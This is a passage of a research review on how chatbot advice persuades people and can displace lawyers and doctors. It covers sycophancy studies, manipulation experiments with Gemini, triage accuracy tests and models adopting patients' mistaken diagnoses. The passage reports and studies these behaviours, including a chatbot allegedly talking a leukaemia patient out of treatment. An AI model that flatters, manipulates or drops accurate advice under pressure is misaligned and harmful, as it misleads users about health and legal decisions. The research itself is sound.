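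Following the advice didn't bring any lasting benefit over talking about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice felt better than those who hadn't, but the same was true of people who followed tips about hobbies. People who act on suggestions may simply be more motivated or more inclined to report feeling better.

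Giving the chatbot personal information from a few questionnaires raised the share of participants who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. A chatbot that remembers months of conversations about someone's illness could have a larger effect, but this trial did not test that.

An experiment with real money found less influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and said how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, who wrote about 65 words per conversation compared with ChatGPT's 525. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person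 and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance.

When human advisers and ChatGPT suggested an amount, both named about £36 on average, which may help explain why donations hardly differed. The human advisers were ordinary participants. More than a third of the people they advised didn't believe they were talking to a human, but excluding those people didn't change the donation results.

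Landes, Francis and Everett found the opposite mismatch between trust and influence in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, an experiment on everyday moral dilemmas. Participants trusted human advisers more but were equally persuaded by language models. *Tailored to you* (2026), a later study of personalised chatbots, notes that these participants rarely adopted badly justified advice. Together, the two experiments suggest that how much people say they trust an adviser is a poor guide to what they will do.

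### Measuring how far advice moves someone

Psychologists have a standard way to measure influence. A participant makes a first estimate, receives advice on the same scale and then makes a final estimate. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant has moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a lawyer tells a client that her claim is worth $40,000, and she accepts that as her first estimate. A chatbot then tells her it is worth $100,000, and she raises her estimate to $85,000. Her weight on the chatbot's advice is (85,000 − 40,000) / (100,000 − 40,000), or 0.75, because she moved three quarters of the way from the lawyer's figure to the chatbot's. A weight of 0 would mean she kept the lawyer's figure, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted the chatbot's.

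The formula only works when the advice differs from the first estimate; if the chatbot had also said $40,000, it would divide by zero. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to accept a settlement, the weight can only be 0 or 1, and researchers count how many people switch. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), an experiment on advice from a machine-learning model, participants saw the advice only when it contradicted their first decision. In an earlier trial, none of ten students changed a decision that the advice confirmed.

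Researchers can also calculate how much weight a decision-maker gives each of two advisers, such as a lawyer and a chatbot. *Human aversion?* (2025) did this with human and machine advisers, but a language model made the final decisions, so the results don't show how a human client would divide her trust.

The weight on advice measures a change of belief, which is only part of displacement. The client who moved to $85,000 might treat the chatbot's answer as a second opinion and ask her lawyer why the figures are so far apart. Another client might move only to $50,000, a weight of about 0.17, but conclude that the lawyer was lazy and fire him. A high weight also isn't necessarily a mistake. If the claim is worth $100,000, the first client should have moved further.

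### When the professional and the machine disagree

A study of lung cancer screening comes close to a direct test. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 US adults to imagine that a scan had found a small lump in one lung. Some participants read only a radiologist's opinion, and others also read an AI system's. Each opinion recommended either a repeat scan in six months or more detailed imaging immediately. Participants then chose between these two options.

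| Radiologist recommended | AI recommended | Chose imaging at once |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat in six months | (no AI) | 37.0% |
| Repeat in six months | Repeat in six months | 36.7% |
| Repeat in six months | Imaging at once | 52.1% |
| Imaging at once | Repeat in six months | 64.5% |

When the AI system recommended more testing than the radiologist, just over half the participants went against the radiologist. When only the radiologist gave advice, and that advice was to wait, 37 percent still chose immediate imaging, so the AI system's disagreement swayed about 15 in every hundred people.

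The last two rows contain the same pair of recommendations with the advisers swapped. Immediate imaging was 12 percentage points more popular when the radiologist recommended it than when the AI system did, so the radiologist still had more influence.

Participants also rated the radiologist lower when the AI system had recommended more testing than the radiologist did (6.82 out of 10, compared with 7.45 when there was no AI system). The rating did not drop when the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI system. Participants had no way of knowing who was right, and many may have thought that an unnecessary scan was a smaller risk than a missed cancer.

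In the lawsuits over Bowen Wan and Scott Winters, by contrast, ChatGPT allegedly encouraged people to accept less medical care. Madanay and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the difference. People who prefer as little treatment as possible were less inclined than others to agree with a radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI system did. A patient who dislikes a drug may likewise side with whichever adviser offers a reason to stop taking it.

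This setting is still quite different from using a chatbot at home. The AI system was a specialist tool, and its opinion appeared beside the radiologist's in the medical report, which may have suggested that the hospital endorsed it. Unlike real patients, participants couldn't ask either adviser to explain the difference between their opinions.

Patients support the doctor much more strongly in surveys about disagreements between doctors and AI in general. *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, from 2021, asked 229 patients whose diagnosis should prevail if a physician and an AI disagreed. Two thirds chose the physician, a quarter were undecided and only 2.6 percent chose the AI. That survey predates ChatGPT, but the share who chose the AI in the 2026 King's College London survey was also low, at 7 percent.

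Men whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer without treating it gave similar answers in *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians*. None would have fully accepted an AI's recommendation to start treatment, but few would have rejected it outright. Most would have considered it and then asked a provider or done more research, as people do with a second opinion.

The results of these surveys and the lung experiment may differ partly because participants answered different questions. Patients asked whether a doctor or a machine should generally have the final word may think about responsibility and who will look after them. Madanay and colleagues' participants had to decide what to do about a possible cancer, and could choose the AI system's recommendation without saying that machines should overrule doctors.

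### Why other studies find a preference for humans

Some patients prefer a human even when they know that the AI's information is better. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* asked patients at consultations before surgery to choose between an AI with much better information but no contact with a physician, and a physician with poorer information. On average, the patients preferred the physician, including in the groups that had used ChatGPT during the consultation.

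The preference can also affect what people do. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment in which Longoni and colleagues offered participants a free diagnosis of stress. Forty percent enrolled when told a human would make the diagnosis, compared with 26 percent when told a computer would, although the stated accuracy was the same.

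These results seem to contradict the experiments in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers, but *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found both preferences at once. Some of the 142 participants read health information from human professionals, and the rest read text from a language model. The researchers labelled each text as human or AI, regardless of who had written it. Participants trusted the language model's text more, but they also trusted any text more when it was labelled as the work of a human professional. A smaller laboratory study supported both findings.

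People can therefore prefer a chatbot's writing and still prefer to have a human write for them. Experiments that hide the source measure only the preference for the writing. Longoni and colleagues measured only the preference for who provides it, because their participants had to choose before they saw any diagnosis. The legal experiment fits this account reasonably well, since the lawyers' answers caught up with the chatbot's once participants knew who had written them.

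The studies also compare chatbots with different kinds of people. Forum users, untrained volunteers and doctors who answer strangers' questions in a few lines are weaker competition than a professional who has read the file. Three lawyers wrote all the human answers in *Objection Overruled!*, and they had to fit their advice into a paragraph, which lawyers rarely do for a client. Chatbots might lose some of these comparisons if the professional could ask questions first.

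A user who asks a chatbot about a lawyer's letter knows that the letter came from a lawyer and the answer from a chatbot, which should favor the lawyer. But the user may also know that the lawyer charges by the hour or sounded impatient on the phone, and the word "lawyer" may then carry less authority than it does in an experiment.

### Anonymous advice and a professional one knows

Participants in these experiments could reject a professional's advice without losing anything. A client who fires her lawyer may owe fees, face a deadline alone and have to explain the case to someone new. A patient who leaves a psychiatrist may wait months for another. These difficulties probably keep many people with a professional whose advice they have begun to doubt, and could do so even when the advice is bad.

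In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, a study of patients' views on AI in heart care, patients who had known their physicians for a long time said this contributed to their trust, whatever tools the physicians used. A chatbot can also strengthen a patient's trust in a physician when it agrees with the physician. Ding and Wang describe a patient with stomach pain who suspected a virus, but came to trust the physician more after the chatbot and the physician both suggested that diet was a more likely cause.

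A relationship with a professional can also make people more likely to replace them with a chatbot. Participants in an experiment have no grievance against the anonymous lawyer whose paragraph they rate, but a client may read her own lawyer's letter after months of unreturned calls. She may also want a different answer far more than a volunteer does. Experiments with strangers could therefore underestimate how readily people leave a professional they already resent, as well as overestimate how readily they leave a good one.

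A direct test would have to recruit clients or patients who had just received advice they disliked, and assign some of them to a chatbot that disagreed with that advice. An ethics committee would probably reject the study if the advice concerned an epilepsy drug. It might approve a study of small insurance claims in which every participant could discuss the chatbot's answer with an independent lawyer before doing anything irreversible.

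## Experiments on why agreement and confidence persuade

Nobody appears to have run such a trial, but researchers have tested several features that could make a chatbot's advice persuasive. These include agreement with the user, confident wording, length, the number of factual claims and the chance to keep talking. Most experiments changed one feature at a time, and none involved participants' own lawyers or doctors.

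### Agreement with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the best-known study of agreement, reports three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved of the person's behaviour or criticized it. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to either approve of their behaviour or criticize it.

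Participants who discussed a real conflict with the agreeable chatbot felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, or about 25 percent. They were also about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those the chatbot had agreed with apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those it had criticized.

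Participants trusted the agreeable chatbot 6 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. They often described it as "objective" or "fair", though it only repeated their view. Agreement had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. A client may likewise regard a chatbot as neutral because, unlike her lawyer, it earns nothing from her case.

Cheng and colleagues compared agreement only with criticism, so part of the difference could come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In a study of 1,099 people, those who talked to the agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one. In a separate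 three-week study, users of the agreeable chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of a chatbot that challenged them, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one.

A comparison with a neutral chatbot doesn't fully isolate the effect of agreement, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. A neutral chatbot might therefore make people surer of themselves too. A comparison with people who use no chatbot avoids this problem.

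Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made that comparison with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to divide money between investments or how much to give to another person. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or went straight to their final decision. The chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet among participants who chatted, those with opposite leanings ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and did somewhat better on tasks with a correct answer. Simply absorbing the chatbot's slant should have moved them further apart, which is what 82 percent of the 249 researchers surveyed by Conlon and Schwardmann had expected.

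When the chatbot was even more agreeable, it brought people's choices together less, so its agreement did affect them. But their choices were still no further apart than those of people who hadn't used a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery, discount it and still learn from the facts and counterarguments in the answer.

That may work less well for the client with the disappointing letter. Participants had formed their leanings minutes earlier, about tasks the instructions fully described. She may have resented her lawyer for months, and the chatbot has only her account of events. So its agreement is probably more likely to mislead her about her lawyer's motives, where it has few facts to add, than about the law.

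People also seem to want some agreement, but not too much. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the agreeable one, often because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, however, both chatbots were agreeable, and participants found the more agreeable one less useful.

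### Confident wording and length

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can measure its confidence by reading the probability it assigns to each option. Users see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did.

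In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers, although the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, for instance by expressing doubt about an answer with a low probability, participants judged the answers more accurately.

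Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the models answered only 50 to 63 percent correctly. Participants who expected the models to do as well as usual would have overestimated them even if the wording hadn't been misleading. The choice of questions can't explain the effect of length. People may have treated a long explanation as a sign of knowledge, which it often is when an expert writes it. The models, including GPT-3.5, are outdated, and newer ones may express doubt differently.

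Longer answers aren't always more persuasive. ChatGPT's legal answers did well in the experiment by Schneiders and colleagues even though they were shorter than the lawyers', and its long messages had little effect on donations in the lottery experiment.

Confident wording could still put a careful professional at a disadvantage. A lawyer who writes that a client would "probably" do worse at trial may be exactly as certain as the evidence warrants, yet a chatbot that flatly tells the client her claim is strong could sound better informed. Steyvers and colleagues tested only how people judge language models, so it's unclear whether clients would see a lawyer's caution as a weakness or as a sign of honesty.

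### The number of factual claims

A chatbot can produce a dozen relevant-sounding facts in seconds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes such answers persuasive by having language models try to change the views of 76,977 UK adults on political issues such as healthcare and immigration.

The researchers gave the models different strategies, including storytelling and moral appeals. Instructing them to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving participants' opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

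That relationship is a correlation across only eight strategies, and a model that has to provide evidence may also write more clearly or stay closer to the subject. But training that made models more persuasive also tended to increase the number of claims, which makes it more plausible that the claims themselves matter.

The extra claims were less reliable. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when the researchers told it to use information, and fewer than ten with other instructions. With the instruction to use information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent, which works out at nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two.

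The inaccuracies apparently resulted from the number of claims and were not what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A chatbot that made twenty accurate points might therefore be just as convincing as one that got some of them wrong, which would help a client whose lawyer had missed something.

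These results concern politics, where people can reasonably disagree about what to do, and the models had instructions to persuade. A chatbot reviewing a lawyer's letter usually has no such instructions, although a request to list everything wrong with the letter is close to an instruction to persuade. The number of objections might then impress a client even if her lawyer could answer each in a sentence.

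### Beliefs and actions in health and finance

Changing what people believe is easier to measure than changing what they do. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) calls the first persuasion and the second reliance. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both in Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health.

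In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum, such as £1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. Gemini then argued for one of the funds. It was told to use manipulative tactics such as false urgency on some participants, and simply to persuade the others. A control group read cards that favoured one fund. Participants who talked to Gemini were more likely than the control group to move toward the fund it recommended. The conversation also affected their behaviour, making them more likely to stake a small bonus on their final plan.

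In the health experiments, participants chose between two fictitious supplements for a problem such as poor sleep. With the manipulative instructions, Gemini changed more people's minds than the cards did, but talking to it didn't make them significantly more likely to give up part of their bonus for a trial of their chosen supplement. Without those instructions, Gemini was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had.

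People aren't necessarily harder to persuade about health than about money. The health cards contained invented reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, so they were harder to beat. Akbulut and colleagues also suspect that Gemini's safety rules on health made its conversations less engaging. Participants rated Gemini as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects.

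In the same experiments, participants could ask to discuss their plan with a financial adviser, or their supplement with a health adviser. Talking to Gemini didn't significantly change how many did so. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring whether chatbots displace professionals, and it gives no sign that persuasion put people off seeing one. However, the participants had no existing adviser to abandon, and the adviser on offer hadn't contradicted Gemini. The financial adviser's role was to help them apply the plan they had just made.

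### Long and repeated conversations

A client can argue with a chatbot at any hour, which isn't possible with a lawyer's letter. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 percent more than a 200-word message written by the same model. Between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later. The conversations probably contained more text than the message, so the chance to reply may not explain the whole difference.

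Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens over several conversations. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. In one experiment with students, GPT-4.5 argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it tried to talk participants out of a correct answer they had been about 95 percent sure of. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

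| Assistant's first four answers | Gave up their correct answer, with feedback | Gave up their correct answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, participants followed the assistant that had always been wrong about as often as the one that had always been right. The difference between the two rates, 48 and 38 percent, could be due to chance. Participants learned to distrust a bad assistant only when they could see its mistakes. In most of the experiments, trust was high from the first conversation and fell only after visible errors.

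Clients and patients often get such feedback late, and it is rarely as clear as the answer to a physics question. A settlement might look bad for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's advice. Even clear feedback may not stop someone from relying on a chatbot. Dela Torre allegedly kept using ChatGPT to write court filings after the judge had denied her first motion.

More messages did not make the assistant more persuasive, and in one experiment longer conversations were slightly less persuasive, perhaps because people who disagreed argued for longer. The conversations averaged about six messages, so they can't show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot for months, as Wan and Winters did.

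In another experiment, participants accepted GPT-5's answer 83 percent of the time and a human adviser's 65 percent of the time. The human advisers were other participants rather than experts, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Jones and colleagues also found that models succeeded more often when their first message flattered the participant. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, and GPT-5 remained very persuasive even though it flattered far less than GPT-4.5.

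Repeated use can also change whom people want to ask. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 participants either discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day or used none. By the end, those with the agreeable chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as their close friends and family. They felt increasingly understood, even though the chatbot retained nothing between conversations. They didn't become more certain of their views, so the chatbot's appeal seems to have come from making them feel understood.

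In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to the agreeable chatbot expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. The effect was small, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't ask about lawyers or doctors. A lawyer with only ten minutes might compare even worse with a patient chatbot, but people presumably expect less understanding from a lawyer than from a friend.

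*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned conditions made no significant difference. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent, but this doesn't prove that heavy use makes people dependent, because lonely people may turn to chatbots more.

### Persuasion toward accurate beliefs and care

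The features that make bad advice persuasive can also help a chatbot correct a mistake. Jones and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

Their own results suggest that people have some protection against false arguments when they are confident of the right answer. From the combined data, they estimate that a model would persuade about 60 percent of people who were 90 percent sure of a correct answer, and about 77 percent of those equally sure of a wrong one. Among people who were only 50 percent sure, the model was almost equally persuasive whether or not it argued for the truth.

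A patient who knows why her doctor chose a drug may therefore be better able to resist a chatbot's bad arguments against it while staying open to good ones, because she has more to judge them by. The comparison with patients is only suggestive, because participants were judging quiz questions and hadn't heard a professional explain the answers.

AI systems can also persuade people to seek care. In the lung screening experiment by Madanay and colleagues, an AI system's recommendation persuaded some participants to choose immediate imaging. Such a recommendation could save the life of someone whose lump is cancerous.

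### How the mechanisms could combine

Together, these mechanisms could lead a client who already doubts her lawyer to fire him. Suppose he has sent her a short, cautious letter and hasn't returned two calls. The chain below is an inference from separate experiments, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

| Possible step | Closest test | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot agrees with her suspicion, and she becomes surer of it | Cheng and colleagues, on personal conflicts | Suspicion of a professional |
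| Its long, confident answer seems better informed than the letter | Steyvers and colleagues, on test and trivia questions | Comparison with a professional's cautious wording |
| It gives many reasons to reject the lawyer's advice | Hackenburg and colleagues, on politics | Legal or medical disagreements |
| She keeps asking without finding out whether its answers are right | Jones and colleagues, on reasoning questions | Months of use about a real problem |
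| Talking to the lawyer seems like too much effort | Ibrahim and colleagues, on friends and family | Relationships with professionals |
| She fires the lawyer | None of these experiments | The decision itself |

The effects of the separate steps can't simply be added. Longer answers usually contain more claims, so the experiments on length and on facts may partly measure the same thing. Some steps could also work against each other. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the facts and counterarguments in an answer seem to have outweighed its agreement with the user. A chatbot that explains the case in detail might likewise give the client a good reason to accept the settlement.

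The biggest gap in the evidence is the last step, from doubting an adviser to leaving them. A client can believe her lawyer is wrong and still keep him. Akbulut and colleagues found that changes in belief didn't always lead to action, even when acting cost participants only part of a small bonus.

The chain could also lead her to a good decision. If the lawyer has neglected the case, a persuasive chatbot might give her the confidence to leave before she misses a deadline. If his advice is sound, he might stop the chain early by explaining his reasons over the phone, so that she can weigh them against the chatbot's answer.

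## How accurate chatbots are when they contradict a professional

When a chatbot persuades a client to reject her lawyer's advice, whether she gains or loses depends mostly on which of them was right. Researchers have seldom measured how often each is right when they disagree. They usually score AI and professionals separately on the same cases, which shows only who is right more often overall. Most of the good evidence comes from medicine, where answers can often be checked against a later diagnosis.

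### AI and doctors working from the same records

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) made the strongest recent comparison in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, using 76 randomly selected cases from a Boston emergency department. They asked o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, and two experienced physicians for likely diagnoses at three stages of each case. Two other physicians scored the answers and could almost never tell which came from the AI. The table gives the share of cases in which each adviser named the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

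| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The two physicians worked from the same health records as o1, so the AI's lead didn't come from extra information. But they were giving second opinions from text, and a patient's own doctor, who can examine the patient and ask questions, might have done better. The lead also shrank as more information was added to the records. o1 was right in nine more cases than the first physician when patients arrived, but in only two more at admission, a difference that could easily be chance. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Brodeur and colleagues, covered 79 cases and had almost the same gaps.

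Patients also disagree with their doctors about treatment. O1-preview, an earlier release, had a median score of 89 percent on five written cases about what to do next, compared with 34 percent for physicians using their usual resources. It was not significantly better than physicians at listing the dangerous illnesses a doctor must not miss, where wrongly overruling a doctor could do the most harm.

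Adam Rodman, a senior author, acknowledges in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the AI would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. He told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that models are good at questioning patients and combining information a physician has gathered, but not at the rest of the investigation, such as a physical examination. Part of o1's score therefore depended on records written by nurses and doctors, and a patient at home would have to supply that information.

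Chatbots can make errors even with a complete record. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) tested models on real emergency cases of chest pain, releasing the evidence either in stages or all at once, and some models failed under both conditions. Errors of clinical reasoning typically involved giving a single test value more weight than the patient's history and the trend over time. Four emergency physicians in China worked on the same cases and had the highest costs, an average of $613, because they tended to order more tests. A patient who pastes one alarming blood result into a chatbot may get an answer with the same weakness as the models' answers.

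Neither Schneiders and colleagues nor Escher and colleagues scored lawyers' answers for accuracy, so the legal studies have no score comparable to the medical ones. Accuracy is also harder to establish in law, because nobody finds out how a settled case would have ended at trial. The medical results are therefore a poor guide to whether the client in the hypothetical should believe her chatbot or her lawyer.

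### The same models in patients' hands

A model that does well with a written case may do much worse when a patient has to describe the problem. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants then chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they based the choice on. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

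Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 percent. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

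Information was lost both when users described their symptoms and when they used the chatbot's replies. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of all conversations, but many users didn't include it in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation. Only about a third of these were correct, and the ones users chose were hardly more likely to be right. In an extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

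The large drop from 95 to 34 percent was in naming the illness. Accuracy about what to do fell less, partly because the models were wrong almost half the time even when given the full scenario. Participants were also acting out an illness they didn't have. A real patient knows more about their own symptoms and may have a doctor's letter to paste in, which could close part of the gap. Newer models may also ask better questions.

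Bean and colleagues then repeated the trial with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, more often than the human participants did, and the simulated results barely predicted which scenarios people would find hard. Tests that use simulated patients, including most sycophancy tests, may therefore miss some of what goes wrong with real users.

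### Advice on how urgently to see a doctor

Bad advice about urgency can keep a patient away from a doctor, as it did with the Swiss man who stayed at home after a transient ischaemic attack. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 case descriptions, varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and collected 960 answers. In each answer, ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department). In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies, or 52 percent, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of sending the patient to the emergency department.

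That figure comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 answers. Pooling the two sets would give an error rate of 17 percent. The asthma answers are still worrying, because ChatGPT Health correctly described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of breathing trouble and then explained it away.

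The required answer format may also have made the results look worse. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) concludes that part of the measured failure came from forcing advice with more than one level of urgency into a single letter. For example, a chatbot might tell someone with asthma to see a doctor tomorrow but go to hospital at once if they can't finish a sentence. That advice could save the patient's life, but it can't be recorded as a single letter.

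Other chatbots had lower error rates in later tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems, and *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compares two chatbots with the British health service's online symptom checker.

| Cases | Chatbot | Answers that weren't urgent enough |
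|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack and diabetic emergency | ChatGPT Health | 33 of 64 |
| Four textbook emergencies | ChatGPT Health | 0 of 128 |
| High-risk breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 |
| High-risk breathing problems | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 |
| High-risk breathing problems | Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 |
| Five emergencies, including sepsis and stroke | ChatGPT | 0 of 5 |
| Five emergencies, including sepsis and stroke | Gemini | 0 of 5 |

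The rows aren't directly comparable because the cases and scoring differ. On the last five emergencies, the chatbots did better than the official symptom checker, which referred a patient with a sight-threatening eye condition for a phone call with a nurse. Mental health may be harder for chatbots. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, 10 percent of ChatGPT's answers, 16 percent of Gemini's and 22 percent of the Chinese chatbot Doubao's weren't urgent enough.

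Chatbots can also be too cautious. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor in 65 percent of answers about problems that patients could have watched at home. If such a patient's own doctor had told them to wait, the chatbot would have contradicted good advice, though with less risk than if it had told a patient who needed care to stay home.

None of these tests included advice from the patient's doctor. The closest substitute is a set of cases in which relatives or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, these comments raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3 to 13.3 percent. Nearly all the changed answers were still medically acceptable, so the effect on safety was small. A doctor's reassurance might influence a chatbot more, and would be a better reason to change a recommendation.

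Results for one version of a chatbot may not apply to another, even if both use the same underlying model. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compared answers from GPT-5.3 in ChatGPT, in ChatGPT Health and through the API, the interface programmers use. It points out that the instructions, tools and safeguards around the model can differ. Many researchers test only the API, and patients may never see the answers it gives.

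### Giving way to a mistaken patient

An accurate first answer helps little if the chatbot drops it as soon as the patient objects. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025 a chatbot falsely convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse, so he refused the treatment. His son contacted two doctors who had written a study the chatbot cited, and they contradicted the chatbot's advice. Riley relented too late and died of the cancer.

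Manoranjan and colleagues tested how readily nine models adopt a patient's mistaken belief. Each model read a case and ranked its five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis in three messages, without mentioning any new symptoms. On average, the models came to rank the patient's diagnosis first in 23.2 percent of conversations, and in 32.1 percent when it was a plausible alternative to the correct diagnosis.

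The two newest models tested gave way less often. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a plausible alternative in 10.7 percent of conversations, and GPT-5.6 Luna did in 15.7 percent. When the patient named an invented disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted it, and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it 2.8 percent of the time. Both were the free versions of their companies' chatbots when tested, but newer models have since come out.

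These figures understate how often the models abandon their diagnoses, because they leave out switches to a third diagnosis that the patient never mentioned. With those included, Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned its leading diagnosis in 29.5 percent of the conversations about a plausible alternative, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 41.5 percent. Some of the abandoned diagnoses were wrong, but on cases from medical licensing exams, the changes lowered both models' accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

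The models adopted the wrong diagnosis most often when the simulated patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had dismissed for years. They did so in 43.0 percent of these conversations on average, though the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 was only 9.3 percent. Patients who already distrust their doctors may therefore get the least reliable answers. Some of these patients are right about their illness, since rare diseases often take years to diagnose, but in this experiment the patient's belief was always wrong and the story contained no new medical evidence.

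One limit of the test is that Manoranjan and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have helped the models either resist the patient's belief or rationalize it. Another is that the simulated patients used more medical vocabulary than most real patients would.

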